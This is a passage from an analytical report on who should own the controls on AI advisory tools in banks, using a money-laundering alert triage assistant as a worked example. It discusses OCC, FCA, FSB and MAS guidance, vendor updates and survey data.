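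Some harmful influence is also legal. Suppose an assistant's cautious wording leads loan officers to refuse loans to many creditworthy small businesses. If the officers record accurate reasons and treat applicants fairly, compliance may find nothing wrong, even though the refusals hurt both the bank and the businesses.

### The OCC's Super Intelligence framework

The OCC issued a framework on 4 November 2026 that broadly supports shared control. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, says the framework is meant to help examiners evaluate banks' use of Super Intelligence (SI), or AI. It creates no requirements for banks, and they are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It may still shape the routine examinations in which supervisors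 already ask about AI, mainly to gather facts, according to Tolomia (2026).

The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate category of risk. SI can create or increase operational, compliance or credit risk, and banks should manage its contribution to each alongside other sources of the same risk. They do not have to set a separate SI risk appetite, which would state how much SI risk they will accept. This guidance is closer to Hsu's first two approaches than to his third, although a bank may still build its own AI framework.

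The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two of the components appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human-in-the-loop and on-the-loop controls; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management |
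| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency; human-in-the-loop and on-the-loop controls |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

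Large banks already have functions responsible for most of these components. No component is devoted to influence on staff, which fits best under human-in-the-loop controls. Performance monitoring is also relevant, because Morrison Foerster notes that it may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A missed money-laundering case is such an event.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much power to act the system is given) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Other factors include whether the bank can reverse and explain a decision.

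The OCC notes, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The comparison is sensible in general, but a bank could be too quick to apply it to the triage assistant. The assistant's summaries are internal drafts, but an investigator may close an alert because of one. Its ranking also has more agency than its advisory label suggests, because it determines, without human oversight, what happens to the alerts that nobody opens. A classification that considers the whole queue should therefore put the assistant well above an ordinary drafting tool.

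The framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance on models leaves out. A bank that follows this division and gives the summary and the score to different teams may never test the two together.

### AI features in products the bank has already approved

Shared control works only if the functions know there is something to review. A new supplier, installation or model normally triggers a review, but a vendor can add AI to an existing product without any of these. In WatersTechnology's *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*, the risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey warns that banks may be caught unawares if they do not track their vendors' plans for AI, and recommends contract terms and exit plans as safeguards. This is one practitioner's view, and figures on how often such features escape review seem scarce.

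Suppose a bank approved a case-management product five years ago to store alerts and hand them out in order of arrival. The vendor's latest update adds an AI feature, on by default, that predicts how long each alert will take and puts the quickest first.

Each week the bank gets 800 simple alerts, which take 15 minutes each, and 200 complicated ones, which take an hour. Eight of the simple alerts and 32 of the complicated ones are truly suspicious. The team has 150 hours a week, and investigators recognise every suspicious case they open.

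| One week | Order of arrival | Quickest first |
|---|---|---|
| Simple alerts reviewed | 300 | 600 |
| Complicated alerts reviewed | 75 | 0 |
| All alerts reviewed | 375 | 600 |
| Suspicious cases found | 15 | 6 |

The team reviews 60 per cent more alerts but finds 60 per cent fewer suspicious cases. It will not catch up, because the simple alerts alone would take 200 hours a week.

Each function could nevertheless approve the feature. Technology staff find that the update installs cleanly and loses no alerts. The third-party team sees the same vendor and contract, and a faster service. If validators hear about the feature at all, they may find that it predicts handling times accurately. Compliance staff sample the closed alerts and find a good reason for each closure. They may eventually notice that the bank is filing fewer reports, but they would still have to connect the fall with a software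 update. Tracking the age of the oldest unopened alert would give an earlier warning.

A contract can help the bank learn about such changes. The 2023 guidance in the Federal Register suggests that suppliers notify banks of significant strategic or operational changes, such as mergers, new subcontractors, the departure of key staff and "other business initiatives" that could affect the service. A bank could argue that this last phrase covers a new AI feature, but a safer contract would name such features, require notice before release and have the vendor deliver them switched off.

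EU law gives firms more help. DORA's rule on changes covers all changes to ICT systems, and its definition of an ICT asset includes software that a firm uses, whether or not the firm owns it. But a bank cannot test an update on the vendor's servers until it learns of the update. If the vendor brings in an outside AI company to support a critical or important function, EU subcontracting rules may also help. *Article 6 Termination of the contract* (Springlex, 2025) allows a firm to reserve the right to end the contract if the supplier makes a material change to its subcontracting despite the firm's objection. That right does not help if the vendor built the feature itself.

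The bank cannot send every update to four departments, so it also needs a simple way to pick out those that need a full review. Whoever reads the vendor's release notes could check whether an update changes what staff see, the order in which they see it or which cases reach them. The quickest-first feature changes the order, so it would go to a full review even if the vendor described it as a productivity improvement. An update that only fixes a printing fault would not need a full review.

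### Duplicated work and gaps between reviews

Critics of shared control object that it wastes effort. Four functions may ask the same vendor for the same test results, each on its own form, and at a small bank one person may do several of these jobs. Four three-week reviews would delay a useful tool by 12 weeks if done one after another, but by only three if the functions worked at the same time from one set of documents.

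Banks can also share some of the work with each other. The 2023 guidance allows joint due diligence if each bank considers whether the conclusions fit its own circumstances. Hsu suggests developing good vendor arrangements for community banks as a group, so they do not have to copy the largest banks. Sharing can save much of the effort of checking a supplier's finances and security, but it cannot replace tests with a bank's own reviewers, because two banks may give the same product to teams with very different workloads.

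The functions may also disagree. Suppose a vendor's update fixes a security hole but also changes the alert ranking. Technology staff want it installed today, while validators want two weeks to test the new ranking. Both are doing their jobs properly, and the bank needs someone who can decide between them. That person might install the update immediately and have the team review extra low-ranked alerts until the tests finish.

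The more serious objection is that sharing control can leave some checks to no one. In the quickest-first example, every function could be right about its own part and the bank would still find fewer suspicious cases. Another approval of the same kind would not help, because no function was responsible for checking whether the team still found those cases after the update.

Supporters reply that an oversight committee can close this gap, as in Hsu's first approach. The committee could keep one record for each use of AI, listing the decision the system supports, the results of each review and any open objections. It could also require one test of the whole process before approving a system with serious consequences. Testing the quickest-first feature on old alerts with known answers would have exposed the problem before launch.

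EU banks already have part of the legal basis for this. Under DORA, a firm's management body must set clear roles for all ICT-related functions and ensure that they communicate, cooperate and coordinate in good time. That provision does not mention model validators or the managers of a triage team, so the bank itself would have to add them to the committee.

A committee also needs the power to delay a release or suspend a feature, and a way to act between meetings. If it meets monthly and the vendor updates the product weekly, investigators could work with a bad ranking for several weeks before the committee discusses it.

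Even a committee with these powers depends on what its members tell it. A TD Bank executive, speaking to an oversight committee, praised the bank's testing below the alert thresholds, though that testing had largely stopped. A committee is harder to mislead in this way if it asks to see the latest sample of unreviewed alerts, with its date and the number of suspicious cases found.

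## The case for one owner of the whole decision process

A committee can order a test of the whole process, but if the bank later misses a money launderer, each member can truthfully say that their own part worked. People who favour a single owner want one person to answer for the decisions that the bank's software, screens and staff produce together.

Supporters of a single owner mainly argue that the AI's influence comes from several parts of the process together. The summary on the furniture importer misled the investigator because the customer file was four years old, its date was on another tab, and the investigator was short of time. A newer file, a visible date or a shorter queue might each have kept the alert open. One department updates the files, the vendor designs the screen, and somebody else sets the staffing budget, so choosing between these remedies takes a person with authority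 over all of them.

The choice matters because the parts of the decision process interact. Suppose 100 of a bank's alerts each month should lead to a report, and the bank can afford either a better ranking or more investigators. The invented figures below show what might happen.

| Arrangement | Deserving cases that reach a reviewer | Share recognised | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70 | 60% | 42 |
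| Better ranking, reviewers as careful as before | 85 | 60% | 51 |
| Better ranking, reviewers trust it and check less | 85 | 45% | about 38 |
| More investigators, so more time per alert | 70 | 80% | 56 |

Validators who are responsible only for the ranking would report the same success whether or not the reviewers became careless, since 15 more deserving cases reach the team either way. If the reviewers do become careless, though, the bank files fewer reports than it does today. Hiring investigators is the best option here, but neither the validators nor the technology staff can hire them.

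Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) think that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they had the technology. An investigator who approves one summary at a time can't tell that summaries across the team have become more reassuring since the last update, and has no say over the alerts below the cut-off.

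The officials' argument does not settle who should be responsible. A firm could divide a process among several people without leaving gaps, although the quickest-first example suggests that this is difficult.

### A business executive or a central AI function

In one version of single ownership, the owner is the executive who already answers for the decision, such as the head of consumer lending. For the triage assistant, this would be the head of financial-crime operations, even at a bank where that person works in compliance. Such an executive can usually change the team's targets, move staff and stop using a tool. The executive also bears the consequences, since a bad lending process eventually produces bad loans.

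The other version gives the job to a central AI risk function with its own rules, as in the separate AI framework that Michael Hsu describes. This is useful mainly because one system often serves several decisions. The same language model may draft alert summaries, credit memos and replies to complaints, with a different executive responsible for each decision and none of them responsible for the model. If the head of lending asks for more concise text, the other two teams may get shorter text too. A central function can see all three uses and compare what happens in each.

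WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that banks generally treat AI either as a model risk for specialised teams to manage or as an enterprise risk for senior leadership to oversee. Model teams are in charge for now. Treating AI as an enterprise risk still leaves open who owns it, because senior leaders could pass the responsibility to business executives or to a central team.

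The Financial Stability Board describes a global bank that moved towards central control of its AI. The bank began with research, then put AI into internal tools that tens of thousands of employees used. Over a couple of years it found that letting each part of the business develop its own AI had limits, so it created a central group that reports to the chief executive. The group decides which uses come first, coordinates their launch and makes sure every business applies the same risk, security and compliance standards.

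The case study shows that a large bank found central coordination useful, but it doesn't show that coordination improved decisions. The group's two jobs can also conflict. The FSB calls it an "enterprise accelerator", so its leaders may look successful when many tools launch quickly, and they may be slow to suspend a popular one. A bank that wants a central function to own risk would do better to separate that function from the people who promote AI.

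### What a named manager answers for in the UK

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) already provides a legal framework for holding individuals responsible at banks, insurers and investment firms. Its senior-manager part makes named individuals answerable for a firm's regulated activities. They must take reasonable steps to stop the firm breaking the rules, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains.

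To penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach, the regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Even so, a manager with no records will find it hard to answer the case.

There is no agreed list of reasonable steps for an advisory system. Suppose two banks with the same triage assistant miss the same money launderer, whose alert nobody opened. At one bank, the responsible manager can produce an investigator's signature for every closed alert. These signatures are irrelevant to an alert that nobody opened. At the other bank, the manager can produce:

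- a recent sample of alerts from below the cut-off, with the number of suspicious cases in it;
- the results of a test in which investigators received some deliberately wrong summaries;
- a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before it changes the ranking or the screen;
- a dated decision to hire more staff after the sample turned up missed cases.

The second manager has a much better case, although the bank missed the same criminal. But the sample could also count against a manager who ignored it, which gives a cautious manager a reason not to ask for one. The bank should therefore require the sample rather than leave the choice to the manager.

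SM&CR does not by itself give the decision process a single owner. A bank's chief risk officer, its head of operations and its money-laundering reporting officer can all be senior managers, and the triage assistant affects the work of all three. The bank would have to record which of them is responsible for the combined result. The duty to prevent breaches is also limited to regulatory ones, so it may not apply to an assistant whose cautious wording leads loan officers to lawfully turn away creditworthy businesses.

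### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA published his review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, on 6 July 2026. It anticipates systems that recommend actions, initiate transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits, so it covers both advice and autonomous action.

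Burning Cost's *FCA long term AI review* (2026), a blog's account of Mills's remarks before the review was finished, reports that he asked what "reasonable steps" means for a firm whose pricing model includes components the firm did not build and is updated on a schedule the firm did not approve. The same question applies to a manager whose vendor turned on the quickest-first feature overnight. That manager could not have tested the feature beforehand, but could have asked for a contract that required notice and could have seen that complicated alerts were getting older.

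The Mills Review left the rules unchanged, finding the regulatory framework sound but under strain as the human role changes. One of its seven priority recommendations, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), is that the FCA should clarify how SM&CR and its other governance expectations apply as AI becomes more autonomous. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the senior managers' rules to stay unchanged, with clarification to follow.

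Lawyers were not satisfied. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that respondents had asked for no AI-specific rule changes, but that how "reasonable steps" applies to senior managers remains an open question. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* raises the question of what happens when the human in the loop disappears. By mid-November the FCA had published findings on good practice, but according to Rundle's opinion piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), they shed little light on what the regulator expects. The piece's headline refers to an "accountability gap" among senior managers.

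The criticism seems fair for advisory systems, although law firms earn money from uncertainty and so have some reason to stress it. Much of the concern is about autonomy, and a triage assistant that passes cases to an investigator looks reassuringly familiar by comparison. A manager reading about autonomous AI could conclude that a signature on each case is still enough.

If the FCA published more detailed rules, such as a list of ten steps, managers might follow them and stop looking for other problems. The FCA could instead describe the kind of evidence it expects, such as an estimate of missed cases, and let firms choose how to obtain it.

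### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB's June 2026 consultation is compatible with both versions of single ownership. Firms may organise AI governance centrally, leave it to business units or combine the two. In the FSB's view, a central model brings consistent standards, while a decentralised one gives business units flexibility and uses their specialist knowledge.

Firms should define roles clearly and record who is accountable for each use of AI. The people who oversee a system may change during its life, so the FSB suggests a responsibility matrix that lists them at each stage. It also wants the staff who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who designed it. A matrix can list six people and still leave it unclear who is accountable for the result. A bank could fix this by making one top executive accountable and giving everyone else a specific task.

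The consultation separates materiality from risk, two ratings that banks often merge. Materiality is how important a use of AI is to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations. Risk is the harm the use could do to the firm or its customers. An AI agent with a trivial task can still be high-risk if it has access to sensitive data.

Firms also assess risk before controls (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). This could prevent the double counting of reviewers described earlier. A firm would assess the triage assistant's inherent risk without counting the investigators' review. That review could then reduce the residual risk, but only as far as tests showed that the investigators caught wrong advice.

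The FSB asks firms to assess whether human overseers are effective and to reward them for the quality of their decisions. For generative and agentic AI, it suggests investigating cases where people consistently approve recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also gives fully automated decisions in critical business areas as an example of what a board might prohibit. Such a ban could lead firms to use more advisory systems in those areas, which would make checks on the reviewers more important.

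About 120 organisations and individuals responded, judging by the FSB's (2026) published list. The GFMA (2026), a trade group for large financial and capital-market firms, sent one of the more detailed letters. It broadly supported the practices but wanted the final report to state more clearly that firms can use their existing frameworks, without "parallel AI-specific governance structures". That is an argument against a central function with its own rules, but not against a central team that coordinates the existing frameworks.

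GFMA also objected to any wording that might require human oversight of every use. For low-risk internal tools, it said, automated alerts and independent testing may work better than a manual step that adds nothing, and business units might test and monitor such tools without the second line. It wanted firms to define materiality for themselves. All of this would save its members money. But GFMA also said that firms should judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. That standard is demanding because a bank must measure what its reviewers do in order to meet it.

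In its letter, GFMA asked for clear accountability "at the firm level". A bank as a whole can pay a fine, but a person has to decide that the triage team needs ten more investigators. GFMA also argued that firms cannot control risks deep in a supplier's technology when the supplier withholds information. That is a reasonable limit on what an owner can know about the model, but the owner can still count missed cases.

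Devin, an individual respondent, argued in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that firms should be able to show why relying on a particular AI output was justified at the point of decision. This proposal suits important individual decisions better than long queues. A loan officer could record the justification for a large loan in a few sentences, but an investigator with 30 alerts a day would probably start pasting in the same sentence, and nobody would record anything about alerts that were never opened.

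The FSB's final report, from October, recommends that firms establish clear responsibilities and governance structures for AI. According to DIGIT, the revisions since June added considerations on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The practices are not binding, but supervisors may still use them. Freas, Werry and Simon, lawyers at Skadden, analysed the consultation version in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*. They expected the practices to influence supervision and read them as a case for extending existing frameworks rather than starting a stand-alone AI programme.

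### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS expects institutions to assign clear accountability for overseeing AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and adapt their approach to the level of risk.

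Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* describes a proposal that tied the amount of control to how deeply a firm depends on AI. Firms that use AI as an integrated part of their business processes would need comprehensive measures, while others would need only basic policies. A bank whose assistant ranks every money-laundering alert has clearly integrated it, even though a person closes each alert the team opens. The degree of dependence is a better starting point than whether the AI makes the final decision.

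Under the final guidelines, institutions are also accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This partly answers Mills's question, since a bank in Singapore cannot blame the vendor for a component it did not build. But the bank still has to decide which executive will answer for the component.

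Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the requirements on oversight and risk-management systems, and another year to meet those on life-cycle controls and capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A bank that meets each requirement only when it is due could have an accountable executive for a year before it has all the controls needed to see how the system performs. It would be sensible to start measuring missed cases as soon as the executive takes over. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agentic AI needs, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*.

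### Executives who lack skill or gain from speed

Critics of business ownership say that a head of lending or financial crime may not understand the technology. If a vendor says its ranking is 98 per cent accurate, the executive might not realise that a system that finds nothing can score just as well. The usual reply is that executives already answer for things they could not build, such as payment systems. They need to understand what the tests measured and what the results mean for their decisions, while validators design and check the tests.

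This works only if the executive knows enough to notice when an important test is missing. The FSB recommends targeted training for senior managers, but a short course may not teach them to do that. A bank could instead give every owner the same few questions to ask, including how many suspicious cases the system failed to show and who estimated that number.

Incentives are harder to fix. Suppose the head of a triage team halves the time allowed for each alert, which saves £600,000 a year and adds 60 missed cases. The saving appears in this year's budget, but the missed cases may never be discovered, or may be discovered only after that manager has changed jobs.

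Personal liability changes the owner's incentives somewhat, but it does not remove the problem. FinCEN penalised a U.S. Bank official who had kept the caps on alerts despite warnings, but only after years of missed reports. The case shows that an identifiable person with authority can still make the wrong choice, although one case cannot show how many other managers the threat of a penalty has deterred. The owner should therefore not also measure the result. Validators or internal auditors could choose the sample of unopened alerts and report their findings to both the owner and the owner's superior.

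### Central functions that take over responsibility

A central AI function has less reason to favour speed in any one team, but business managers may stop feeling responsible for a system once the experts have approved it. If investigators later start accepting every summary, the manager may assume the central team is watching for this, while the central team assumes the manager would have mentioned it.

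The central function may also lack the power to fix the problem. It can suspend the triage assistant, but it usually cannot hire more investigators or change their targets. In the example at the start of this section, the best remedy was to give investigators more time per alert, which a central function without a say in the staffing budget could only recommend.

A central team also has limited capacity. Suppose a bank has 300 uses of AI and a central team of six, each of whom can complete 11 full tests a year. The team would need about four and a half years to test everything once, and many systems would have changed by then. It would have to concentrate on the uses with serious consequences and leave the rest to the business.

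These objections favour making an executive the owner, with a central team that sets common standards and can suspend a system that fails them. In a bank that adopts this arrangement, the central team's approval should confirm only that the tests met the bank's standards. The executive would sign a separate statement that the process finds an acceptable share of suspicious cases with the current staff, and any successor would have to see the latest results before signing it.

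## How the ownership arrangements compare in practice

Banks can assign the controls on an advisory system to model risk management, divide them among existing functions, or make one executive accountable for the whole decision. No published study seems to measure which works best. But one can compare them by working out who, under each arrangement, would notice specific failures of the triage assistant and who could stop them.

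### Five failures of the triage assistant

Where model risk management leads, validators own the assistant's controls. In the shared arrangement, validators, technology staff, the third-party team and compliance each control their own part, and a monthly committee brings them together. Where there is a single owner, the head of financial-crime operations is accountable for the result and the other functions advise. The entries in the table are inferred from these stated remits, not measured.

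| Failure | Model risk leads | Functions share | One owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor update changes the ranking | Notice: validators, when they rerun old alerts. Stop: validators | Notice: third-party team, if the contract requires the vendor to tell it. Stop: technology staff | Notice: the owner, from the next sample of unread alerts. Stop: the owner |
| A summary omits a decisive fact | Notice: validators, if their remit covers generated text. Stop: validators | Notice: compliance, if it compares closed alerts with the source. Stop: technology staff, once compliance objects | Notice: senior investigators who check summaries for the owner. Stop: the owner |
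| Overrides fall almost to zero | Notice: validators, from override records. Stop: only in part, as validators cannot add review time | Notice: nobody has a clear duty. Stop: the committee, if it can change workloads | Notice: the team's manager, who may welcome the speed. Stop: the owner |
| A new screen hides older alerts | Notice: probably nobody, as the model is the same. Stop: technology staff, if somebody tells them | Notice: technology staff, if they test for it. Stop: technology staff | Notice: the owner, from the age of the oldest unread alert. Stop: the owner |
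| The bank cannot reconstruct why it closed a case | Notice: validators, if they try to reproduce an old output. Stop: validators, by restricting use until records improve | Notice: compliance or internal audit, from a sample of old cases. Stop: technology staff, by adding records | Notice: the owner, perhaps only when a supervisor asks. Stop: the owner |

Noticing and stopping both take time, and the bank misses cases during both:

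extra missed cases = extra missed cases per day × (days to notice + days to stop).

Suppose the vendor's new ranking causes the bank to miss two suspicious cases every working day. Validators who rerun a fixed set of old alerts each week notice within five working days and restrict the ranking a day later, so the bank misses at most 12 cases. An owner who relies on a quarterly sample might take 60 working days to notice, and the bank would miss 120 cases even if the owner then acted at once. A third-party team whose contract requires advance notice of updates could prevent any missed cases, but if the vendor mentions only "performance improvements", the ranking might go untested.

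Under all three arrangements, the bank finds a misleading summary only if somebody compares it with the source. Compliance staff who sampled the furniture importer's closed alert would read that the deposits matched the business on file. They would have no reason to object unless they opened the file and saw its date.

Staff may be overriding the assistant less often only because the vendor has improved it. Validators can plant wrong advice to test whether staff still catch errors. If they don't, the remedy is often to give them more time per alert, which only the owner or a powerful committee can do. The owner also has a reason not to check, since a team that never overrides the assistant clears its queue faster.

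The new screen could lead investigators to miss older alerts even if the software has no faults. Suppose it opens on the past week's alerts and puts older ones behind a filter. The ranking would pass validation because the scores are unchanged, and a technical test would confirm that the filter works as designed. Investigators would still be busy, so their workload would not show that older alerts were going unread. Tracking the age of the oldest unread alert would expose the problem within days, but someone has to be responsible for doing it.

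Lost records are different because no one can recover them later. If a supervisor asks next year why the bank closed the importer's alert, the investigator may have left and the vendor may have replaced the language model. Running the summary again would then produce a different text. The bank has to save the score, the summary and the versions of the prompt and screen when the investigator closes the case, because starting to save them later would protect only future cases.

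By this reasoning, validators are best placed to notice a changed ranking, while technology and compliance staff are best placed to notice faults in releases and records. The owner has the widest choice of remedies but depends on others to find most problems.

### What UK firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA, gives some idea of how exposed firms are to such failures. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers responded. Of these, 105 completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. The regulators present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

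Giving advice is by far the most common use of these agents. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents and 80 per cent used them for decision support, so practically every firm with agents has some that advise. Forty-six per cent used agents that act within predefined rules, and 22 per cent used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

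These figures count firms rather than decisions, so a bank whose agent ranks every money-laundering alert counts the same as one whose agent suggests meeting times. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding, so a large share of this advice probably has little to do with credit or financial crime.

Firms often buy the systems that matter most to them. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that outside suppliers provide 39 per cent of all AI systems but 53 per cent of those that firms consider highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Firms also know less about the systems they buy. Seventy-seven per cent of firms reported deep knowledge of the systems they had built, while 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81 per cent relied on vendor assurance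 and contracts.

This is a problem for a bank that wants model risk management to own an assistant rented from a vendor. When the regulators asked about governance difficulties, 54 per cent of respondents picked applying model risk management principles to vendors' models. However, 49 per cent picked overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence, which would be difficult for any owner. The survey therefore identifies difficulties but doesn't show which owner handles them best.

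Generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported systems. A bank that limited its validators to the models covered by the new US guidance would leave more than half of such systems to someone else. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17 per cent of uses, although the two categories are not identical.

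DIGIT reports that 94 per cent of the firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Falling overrides and hidden alerts both arise after launch, so a bank without monitoring could miss them whichever of the three ownership arrangements it uses.

The 2024 survey suggests that firms mix the arrangements when assigning accountability. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that 84 per cent of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, and 72 per cent said executive leadership was accountable for individual uses. Yet most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. An executive accountable for the bank's AI framework could truthfully say that someone else is accountable for the triage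 team's missed cases.

### What the FCA and state examiners look for

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's contact with the industry, supervision of firms and AI testing programmes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the review covers three areas: the Consumer Duty (the FCA's rules on good outcomes for retail customers) and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, and it followed a parliamentary committee's call for practical guidance by the end of 2026.

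O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the FCA sees a risk of firms relying too heavily on the companies that provide their AI. Given the survey results, the warning applies to many firms. A bank relies too heavily on its vendor if it can answer a question about missed cases only with the vendor's test results, because the vendor does not know how many alerts the bank's team leaves unread.

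The FCA reminded firms in November that regulatory obligations for agentic AI stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Firms therefore cannot blame the software or its supplier. All three ownership arrangements are compatible with this rule, since a senior manager can answer to the FCA while validators, a committee or a business executive runs the controls.

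Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and have evidence ready. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect enforcement as well as supervisory action over failings the regulator detected at more than 200 firms.

US state supervisors have prepared more specific material for their examiners. According to the Targeted News Service, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI supervisory framework on 16 September for state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the framework as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank should therefore be ready to answer questions about its AI, produce supporting documents and explain how risky it considers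 each use.

State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, so the playbook can reach many banks that the federal guidance on models largely leaves out. A bank that rents one triage assistant could sensibly keep a single file containing the vendor's contract, the reasons for the assistant's risk rating, the tests of the latest update, the most recent sample of unread alerts and the name of the person who can switch the assistant off. If a bank with shared control needs a month to collect these documents from four departments, its committee probably does not have a clear view of the assistant.

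### A consultancy's governance index

Some consultancies score banks on how mature their AI governance is. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) bases its scores on a survey of 135 senior leaders at large banks, using 41 indicators grouped under policies, organisational structure, controls, skills and monitoring. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if banks believe theirs is weak and worth improving.

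By this measure, 87 per cent of the banks could improve, and organisational structure was the weakest area. Banks with higher scores were more likely to treat AI as a risk that runs through existing risk categories, which fits shared control. They were also more likely to have a visible AI leader, such as a chief AI officer. Lower scores were more common where AI governance was part of a broader role in the business, or where the bank relied on its chief risk officer to lead it.

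This need not count against making a business executive the owner, because Deloitte asked who leads AI governance across a whole bank, not who is responsible for one team's decisions. A chief AI officer can set the bank's standards while the head of financial-crime operations answers for the alerts. Organisational structure is also one of the five parts of the index, so some of the link between structure and score may come from how Deloitte built it.

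Deloitte's financial claim is weaker. A score ten points higher was associated with revenue growth ten percentage points higher, which would double the average bank's growth. Deloitte controlled for the extent of AI use, location, workforce size and the bank's age. But the growth took place between the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25, before the survey measured governance in 2026, so fast-growing banks may have had more money to spend on governance. The index also doesn't count missed cases or wrong decisions, so it cannot show which arrangement leads to better decisions.

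It also found that at 72 per cent of the banks, the central register listed fewer than half of the uses of AI, and no owner can control an assistant that the bank does not know it has.

### Who does what for the triage assistant

A workable arrangement makes one person responsible for the outcome and has other people do the testing. The head of financial-crime operations would be responsible for the share of suspicious activity that the bank finds and reports, from the payment to the final decision, including payments that never raise an alert.

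The owner can suspend any part of the assistant. The last column of the table lists the people who can also act without the owner's consent.

| Control | Designs it | Operates it | Tests it independently | Can also suspend or block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the monitoring rules | Compliance | Technology staff | Internal audit | Head of compliance, by holding back a new payment service |
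| Vendor updates | Third-party team and technology staff | Technology staff | Validators | Head of technology risk |
| Sample of alerts below the cut-off | Validators | Senior investigators from outside the team | Internal audit | Head of model risk |
| Comparison of summaries with their sources | Senior investigators | Quality reviewers in the team | Validators | Head of model risk |
| Planted wrong advice | Validators | Senior investigators from outside the team | Internal audit | Head of model risk |
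| Changes to the screen or prompt | Triage team and vendor | Technology staff | Validators | Head of technology risk |
| Records of closed cases | Compliance | Investigators and technology staff | Internal audit | Head of compliance |
| Staffing and time per alert | The owner | Triage team's manager | Validators | Chief risk officer, by blocking a cut |

Nobody tests a control they designed or operate. At a bank where the investigators work in compliance, the owner may report to the head of compliance. In that case, the tasks the table gives to compliance should go to a department outside that chain of command, such as legal.

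This arrangement differs from shared control because one person or team has to explain the result and has the authority to change the staffing, the targets and the screen together. Critics may still call it shared control, since the table lists more than a dozen people and teams.

Suspending part of the assistant can also do harm. Without summaries, investigators must read the sources themselves. If each alert then takes 25% longer, the team reviews 120 alerts a day instead of 150, and the furniture importer's alert, ranked 140th, goes unread. The bank should therefore decide beforehand what will replace each part. A faulty ranking should normally be replaced by its previous version, not by order of arrival. The owner and the person who ordered the suspension should both have to agree before the part is used again, and the chief risk officer can decide if they disagree.

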